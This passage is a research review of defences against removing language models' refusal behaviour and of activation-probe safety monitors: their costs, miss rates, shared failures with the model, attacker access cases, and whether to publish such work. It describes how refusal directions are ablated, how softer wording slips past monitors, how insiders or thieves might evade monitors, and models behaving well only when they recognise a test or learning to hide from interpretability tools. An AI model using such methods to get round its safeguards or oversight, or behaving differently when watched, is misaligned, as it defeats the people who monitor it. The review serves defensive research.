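Some defences make the refusal direction hard to estimate, even for people who have the weights. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits a model so that it represents refusal with small random signals, then adjusts later layers to read those signals as refusal. After the refusal direction was removed from Llama 3 8B, a measure of refusal was 7.8 with this defence and 5.7 without it, compared with about 10 before removal. On Gemma 2 9B, the defence raised the same measure from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the intact model's 7.1. Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics also fell from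 56% to 34%.

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and add a decoy. On harmful requests, a few little-used neurons produce a large signal at right angles to the refusal direction, so the mean difference mostly reflects the decoy. Each attempted configuration takes about two minutes to compute. On Llama 3 8B, removing the estimated direction produced harmful answers to 1.8% of requests, down from 85% without the decoy. However, an attacker who adapted to the defence succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 58% against the best of the trained defences.

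Both methods assume that the attacker doesn't have the original model. Truong notes that the defence is pointless if an unprotected version is already public, so the developer has to apply it before the first release. These defences therefore also depend on a secret, but it is the original weights rather than the direction.

Brugere and colleagues try to remove the difference that an attacker measures, while keeping the behaviour. For activations read along the mean-difference direction, they define separability as

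(gap between the class averages)² / (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

The paper's method, INSEP, fine-tunes a model to reduce this quantity. At each step, it recomputes the direction and trains on the harmful and harmless requests that are still easiest to tell apart. Other parts of the training preserve the model's original refusals and its answers to harmless requests, which plain concept erasure would not do.

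The method separates detection from control more clearly than most. In one experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, the researchers compared the mean difference with the direction of the best linear probe. They measured how well each direction distinguished harmful from harmless requests, then how harmful the model's answers became when they removed that direction.

| Model | Direction | AUROC | Harm after removal |
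|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Mean difference | 0.997 | 0.540 |
| Undefended | Best linear probe | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| INSEP | Mean difference | 0.488 | 0.032 |
| INSEP | Best linear probe | 0.999 | 0.036 |

In the undefended model, the probe direction was slightly better for detection and worse for control than the mean difference, as expected from the statistical argument about filters and patterns. After INSEP, the mean difference no longer detected harmful requests. The probe still detected them almost perfectly but gave no useful control. A defender could therefore keep using the probe to monitor this model's activations, and removing the probe's direction would not stop the model from refusing.

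This is consistent with LEACE's theorem about equal class averages, because INSEP only makes the averages nearly equal. INSEP reduced the squared distance between them from 5.06 to 0.05, and the best probe can detect the remaining difference because it lies along directions with very little noise. Brugere and colleagues think this difference reflects the content of the requests rather than refusal, since probes can already detect it at the first layer.

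Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, INSEP lowered the average harm score over five attacks from 0.50 to 0.08. This is the strongest evidence so far that training can protect refusal against removal of an estimated direction, but the attacks mostly used prompts from the same sources as the training data. INSEP gave similar protection in one test with unrelated prompts. A broader search for a direction raised worst-case harm on Llama 3.2 1B to 0.33, still below the undefended model's 0.80. The researchers did not test directions trained against the defended model, which matters because Wollschläger and colleagues have shown that trained directions can succeed where mean differences work poorly.

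### When the attacker can retrain the model

An attacker who fine-tunes the model can ignore the refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues left this threat out of their main evaluation but tested it briefly on Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows harm scores for the undefended model and three of the defences described above.

| Defence | Worst direction-removal attack | Short harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
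| None | 0.832 | 0.727 |
| ReFAT | 0.637 | 0.769 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.527 | 0.716 |
| INSEP | 0.146 | 0.717 |

INSEP's large advantage disappeared. All seven defences ended up within 0.07 of the undefended model, and four were slightly worse than no defence. A longer evaluation on more models could reveal differences, but these results give no evidence that protecting a direction also protects against retraining.

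*HARC* reports a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B. Fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples removed the method's protection, about the same number as for ordinary safety training. Circuit breakers, an earlier defence that changes activations on harmful requests more extensively, kept some of their protection until about 400 examples. *HARC* suggests that its method is easy to undo because it changes the model so narrowly, which is also why it does so little harm to the model's other abilities.

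The difference between 160 and 400 examples might deter a casual user, but probably not a determined one, who can retry offline as often as needed. These defences all leave the model's knowledge in place and change only how it responds. A developer who releases the weights therefore can't rely on them to prevent deliberate retraining, even if they work well against prompts or a particular way of estimating the direction.

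### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can avoid this weakness by never teaching the model the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering documents related to biological threats out of the pretraining data, the text from which a model first learns. Their filter used a list of suspicious terms to find candidates for removal, then a trained classifier to examine them more closely. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered data and compared them with models trained on unfiltered data.

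The filtered models knew much less about the targeted topics, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing material, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of related text. The researchers report that this was more than ten times the resistance of existing defences applied after pretraining, which have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps.

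These figures can't be compared directly with HARC's 160 examples, because HARC measured whether a model would comply with harmful requests, while the filtering experiments measured whether it had acquired knowledge. The contrast still makes sense, because a short fine-tune can teach a model to share what it already knows, but a model that never learned a subject has to learn it from the new examples.

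Filtering the training data also makes the refusal direction much less important. An attacker who removes a model's refusal gets the answer to a dangerous technical question only if the model can produce it. If the filter caught the relevant text and the model can't work out the answer from what remains, the model can only guess, because no change along a refusal direction can supply facts that the weights don't contain.

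O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering removes facts but leaves the model able to read, summarise and reason about documents that an attacker provides. Refusal therefore still matters for such requests, and so do the methods attackers use to remove it.

Filtering also has drawbacks that the other defences avoid. A developer has to choose the topics before pretraining, and filtering out a danger that emerges later requires training a new model from scratch. Filtering removes information for every user, so a vaccine researcher loses the same information as someone planning an attack. The method suits only dangers that depend on specialised knowledge. Writing a convincing fraudulent email takes ordinary language skills, which a developer could not remove without ruining the model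 for everyone else.

The evidence for filtering comes from fairly small models, and the tests measured knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to carry out an attack. A more capable model might reconstruct some of the missing material from general science. Even so, of the defences considered here, filtering has the best evidence of withstanding someone who can change the weights. It works best when the dangerous information is hard to find elsewhere, because an attacker who already has the documents can give them to the model.

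## Whether monitoring of activations is inherently dual-use

A developer who hasn't kept dangerous knowledge out of a model has to rely on refusal, and Google and Anthropic have both built activation monitors to back it up. If building detectors arms attackers, these monitors help the very people they should be stopping. "Dual-use" is the usual term for this, but it can stand for three different claims:

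1. Knowledge about how models represent harm helps both attackers and defenders.
2. The same artefact, a particular trained probe with its weights and threshold, is useful to both.
3. On balance, publishing or deploying the probe helps attackers more than defenders.

The claim about knowledge is true but doesn't settle much. The defences ReFAT and INSEP train against the same difference in average activations that people use to remove refusal, so neither could exist without it. Most security research can likewise help both attackers and defenders. Barez and colleagues themselves compare interpretability with red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

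For most probes, it is doubtful that the probe itself is dual-use. In the AxBench comparison, probe weights steered less than half as well as the difference in mean activations, which anyone with the model's weights can compute without the probe. Production probes can be even less like control directions. The one that Kramár and colleagues selected for their further experiments passes each token's activation through a small neural network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. The direction that lowers this score fastest depends on the starting activation, so the probe contains no fixed direction to add or project out. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* is linear, but it reads every layer at once, so its weights for any single layer are only part of the detector. This doubt would not apply to a probe that developers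 had trained partly to change behaviour.

The claim about the balance depends on who the attacker is, because premises 3 and 4 of the argument must both be true of the same person. The attacker must be able to use white-box access to change activations along the probe's direction (premise 3), and this must give them an ability they lacked (premise 4).

### Access, case by case

A known direction could help an attacker stop the model from refusing or evade the monitor. The table shows who can change activations and who has a monitor to evade.

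| Attacker | Can change activations directly | Faces the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Holder of open weights | Yes | No |
| Chat user of a hosted model | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning customer | No | Yes |
| Thief with a copy of the weights | In the copy | Only on the hosted service |
| Insider at the developer | Depends on the job | Yes |
| Holder of a related open model | In the related model | Only on the hosted model |

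Only the last three rows can combine the two, and each does so only in part.

A monitor is a separate program that reads activations, so someone who downloads a model doesn't have to run it. A direction can then help them only to remove refusal, which ordinary fine-tuning already does, though using the direction saves money and effort. Arditi and colleagues estimate that removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model costs less than $5 of computing, and unlike fine-tuning, their method needs no examples of harmful answers. These savings matter most to people who lack the skill or patience to fine-tune, but they can usually download a model that someone else has already modified. The savings may matter more just after a release, before modified copies appear. They don't depend on having a monitor, since Arditi and colleagues needed only lists of harmful and harmless requests to find the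 direction.

Chat users are in the opposite position, because the monitor checks every request and they have no access to the activations. They can change the activations only indirectly, through their prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that attackers who know which features a monitor relies on may look for inputs that don't activate them. But chat users can't see the monitor's score, so they can't tell how close an attempt came to succeeding. If the service uses several safeguards, they may not know which one stopped them. Premise 4 is weak here too, because attackers already have some success by trial and error. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of attacks that adapt to the defence.

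Customers who fine-tune a model can weaken its refusals through their training examples, but the provider still runs the monitor. The harmfulness signal persisted through such training in Zhao and colleagues' models, so a monitor that reads it might keep working after the model stops refusing. Kramár and colleagues also cite *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* as evidence that probes defend better than language-model monitors against one class of attack on fine-tuning services. Activation monitors may be most useful for models that customers have fine-tuned, since those models may no longer refuse harmful requests.

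A thief with a copy of the weights can do everything that a holder of open weights can, so the probe usually adds little. The probe becomes useful if the thief also wants to use the hosted service, perhaps for tools or computing power that the thief lacks. The thief could then study the monitor on the stolen copy and try to apply the results to the service, but this works only while the two models remain similar. The thief would also need the probe or a good imitation, but someone who can steal a model's weights can probably steal the probe, a much smaller file, from the same company. Good security would therefore protect the monitor better than leaving its design unpublished.

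Some insiders, such as engineers who control the running system, might be able to switch the monitor off, though colleagues would probably notice if it stopped flagging anything. Knowing the relevant directions could help them make a less conspicuous change. But insiders can already read the company's internal documents, so here too publication adds little. Limiting who can change the system and running a second monitor that the same person doesn't control would protect better than withholding the research.

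The hardest case to judge is a company that hosts one model and releases a related open one, as Google does with Gemini and Gemma. If the two models represent harm in similar ways, outsiders can learn about the hosted model by studying the open one. Sadeghi and Becker found that probes kept most of their performance when moved from one model to another, which makes this plausible. However, fitting a map between two models ordinarily takes activations from both, and outsiders have none from the hosted model. They would have to find prompts that work on the open model and hope the same prompts work on the hosted one. Arditi and colleagues note that it is unclear how well such prompts transfer.

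### What monitors cost and what they miss

Whether the balance favours defenders also depends on how much protection monitors provide. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as a user asking a chatbot for medical advice. They trained the probes on conversations written by another language model and tested them on six other datasets, most of which contained real text. The probes needed about a million times less compute than language-model monitors and performed about as well as monitors that used medium-sized models.

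Catching rare events is harder than that comparison suggests. When McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. "High-stakes" is a broader category than "harmful", so the 43% is not an estimate of how much misuse a probe would catch. Training the probe on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used improved it significantly. They conclude that probes should not stand alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, but could work well as a first filter, where a false alarm only triggers a second check and many more false alarms are therefore acceptable.

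Kramár and colleagues studied misuse directly by testing probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table compares a simple linear probe, the more complicated probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor.

| Traffic | Type of error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False alarm | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
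| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Very long harmless prompts | False alarm | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts | Miss | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks | Miss | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Miss | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming | Miss | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

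The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Gemini. It makes fewer errors on three of the eight kinds of traffic in the table, ties on short attack requests and does worse on the other four. Its worst results are on multi-turn conversations and automated red-teaming, where it misses about twice as many attacks as Gemini does. Sending Gemini the 8% of prompts about which the probe was least certain produced a lower overall error than either achieved alone, although the margins of error were wide. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data differ from the training data, so error rates on live traffic may differ from these.

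Anthropic's system monitors both the request and the model's answer. A linear probe scores the exchange as the answer appears, and if the score gets too high, a small language model fine-tuned as a classifier examines the exchange too. The final decision gives the probe and the classifier almost equal weight. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system used about one-fortieth of the compute needed to run a classifier on every exchange.

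In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, people paid to attack the system found one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. No attack worked on all eight. An older Anthropic system without probes had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, almost four times the rate. A rate based on a single discovery is very uncertain, but the new system was at least no easier to break, and it cost about a thirtieth as much to run. The paper compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with a published figure of 0.38% for an earlier system, but its own measurement for that system was 0.073%, which makes the improvement much smaller.

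### When the model and its monitor miss the same requests

Most evaluations of monitors count every harmful request equally, including those the model would refuse anyway. A monitor adds protection only when it catches a request the model would answer. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured these catches separately, using 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request came in several versions with the same intent, some worded more softly than others.

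The target was Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, which had eight attempts at each request. It answered 340 of the softly worded requests at least once, but only 12 of the most plainly worded ones. The softer versions were not simply milder requests. For 86% of the requests that the model refused in plain wording but answered in a softer one, two automated graders, judging against the original request, agreed that at least one answer was harmful.

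Karne then set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The table shows what share of the softly worded requests each monitor caught. The first three monitors read the model's activations, and the other four are language models that read only the text of the request. Latent Guard is Karne's reimplementation of Zhao and colleagues' detector.

| Monitor | Caught, of 340 answered | Caught, of 307 refused |
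|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 21% | 67% |
| Attention probe | 22% | 71% |
| Latent Guard | 24% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 26% |
| Qwen3Guard | 26% | 55% |
| WildGuard | 47% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 55% | 63% |

The linear probe caught about 71 of the answered requests and 206 of the refused ones. An ordinary evaluation would give it a detection rate of 43% (277 of 647), but the model itself refused about three quarters of the requests it caught. If a fine-tuning customer had removed the model's refusals and the probe's readings had stayed the same, all 277 catches would have been requests that the model would otherwise have answered. The same monitor can therefore add much more protection to a model that has lost its refusals.

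The activations suggest why the model and the monitors fail together. Karne measured how far each request lay along a harmfulness direction, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. Softly worded requests averaged about 3.1 when the model refused them and between 1.2 and 1.5 when it answered. Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1 lay between these averages. Softer wording lowers the measurement, so the model tends to answer and the detector tends not to flag the request. Lowering the threshold helps only somewhat. When Karne allowed false alarms on 10% of ordinary prompts, half of the answered requests still fell below the threshold, compared with 14% of the refused ones.

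Part of the problem may be that monitors respond to wording itself. Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations for softly worded requests towards those for plainly worded ones, without changing the text. The guard then flagged 100% of the answered requests, up from 26%. A shift computed only from harmless requests had nearly the same effect, which suggests that the guard wasn't judging harm alone. Karne ran this test on one text guard and did not steer the probes, so it's only indirect evidence about activation monitors.

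Adding more monitors did not help much. Of the 21 pairs of monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. When two monitors had to share the 1% false-alarm limit, flagging a request if either monitor flagged it never beat the best single monitor.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* found that combining a probe with a text classifier worked much better than combining two text classifiers, and that the probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. This seems to conflict with Karne's results, but the two studies measured different things. The errors of a probe and a text classifier can be less correlated than those of two text classifiers and still overlap a good deal. Anthropic's monitors also read the answer, which may contain obviously dangerous material even if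 the request did not, whereas Karne's read only the request. Karne's results are therefore a stronger warning about monitors that check only requests than about those that read the whole exchange.

A monitor that doesn't share the model's failures can be both a better backup and less useful to an attacker. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's first coordinate exceeds 2. A monitor that applies the same rule never catches a request that the model would answer, and anyone who could lower the first coordinate would defeat both. A monitor that flags requests whose second coordinate exceeds 2 would catch a request at (1, 3), which the model would answer, and its weights contain no information about how to stop refusals. INSEP comes close to this second case, because the best probe on the defended model still detected harmful requests, but removing the probe's direction had almost no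 effect on refusal.

Developers thus have a reason to build monitors that don't depend on the same reading as refusal, even if they don't care about dual use. Retraining can help. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all the different wordings, which raised its detection of held-out answered requests from 24% to 89%. Leaving out the reworded harmless examples raised detection to 98%, but the guard then flagged 16% of softly worded harmless requests. Nobody has shown that the same training works for probes, which can only use what the model's activations already contain. Karne's main results also held for a second model, Qwen3 32B, but all the requests were in English and none was part of a longer conversation.

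### What defenders gain from control

Defenders sometimes need to do more with a direction than detect a concept. Models can often recognise that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only during tests will look safer than it is. Barez and colleagues list probes among the promising methods for auditing this awareness. A probe can indicate that a good test result may be misleading, but it can't show how the model would have behaved if it had not recognised the test.

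Steering can give some idea of whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. A developer finds a direction that tracks whether the model takes its situation to be a test, suppresses it, and repeats the test. Anthropic tried this before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the system card, the company's report on its safety tests, the model then misbehaved more often in some of them. If misbehaviour rises much more than it does when steering with random vectors of the same size, the earlier good behaviour probably depended partly on recognising the test.

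Premise 2 helps the defender here. Developers can use the directions that probes detect for such tests, or to strengthen refusal on suspicious prompts, only if models act on those directions. A company also always has white-box access to its own hosted model, while an attacker must steal the model or get an insider's help, so a direction that can be used to both detect and control a concept is likely to help defenders more than attackers. The advantage is smaller for open models, because everyone has the same access and the developer can't monitor or correct a copy after releasing it.

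### Whether to publish

Researchers who have considered the risks mostly favour publishing. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025) survey nearly 70 works in *Interpretation Meets Safety* and warn that people can misuse interpretation methods to break safeguards. They call for stronger defences and a balance between transparency and safety, but don't say where that balance lies.

Barez and colleagues oppose restricting interpretability research itself, but they want researchers to weigh the harm that a detailed analysis of a safety-critical behaviour could do, and to withhold the analysis when that harm is too great. They also recommend that anyone who finds a flaw in a deployed model work with its developer to fix it before publishing, and that developers combine several kinds of safeguard and test them against attackers who know exactly how they work. Such testing makes secrecy less valuable, since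 a monitor that passes doesn't depend on it.

Arditi and colleagues had to make this decision about their own paper, which included a working method for disabling refusal. They argued the method "marginally lowers the bar" for misuse of open models without substantially changing the risk, because people already knew fine-tuning could do the same. They also thought the public needed to know how fragile refusal was before deciding how to regulate open models.

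The argument was reasonable, but it may understate the effect of making something easier. People would probably have made some of the modified models now online by fine-tuning anyway, but a small saving in effort can matter when many people benefit from it. Publication also helped defenders, since ReFAT, INSEP and most of the other defences against removing a direction build on the published result. The case for publishing also depends on what the models can do. Arditi and colleagues judged that the risk from the models of 2024 might be fairly low but could soon become significant, so the same reasoning might not justify publishing a new method of this kind today.

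Publishing a paper about a monitor is easier to justify than publishing one about removing refusal, because it doesn't have to include anything that changes the model's behaviour. Researchers can also release error rates and a general description of the design, which let outsiders judge whether the safeguard works, while withholding the trained weights and the exact threshold, which are much less useful for judging it and could help someone who has stolen the model. Karne released the requests and the monitors' scores but withheld the model's answers, and left out the most sensitive categories of request. Publishing a weakness that several monitors share may help some attackers, but developers who don't know about it will keep adding monitors that miss the same requests.

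In a 2023 online essay, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan weighed the benefits of publication against a different risk, that a better understanding of models would help companies build more capable ones sooner. This concern seems less relevant to a probe that flags harmful requests than to research on how models reason or learn.

Barez and colleagues also raise a possibility that involves no human attacker. If developers deploy interpretability tools or publish descriptions of them, sufficiently capable models may learn to represent information in ways the tools can't detect. Better tools would then create pressure for models to become harder to inspect. This concern is still speculative. Keeping papers private would address only part of it, because training a model against a monitor's output could have the same effect even if the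 model had no access to a description of the monitor.
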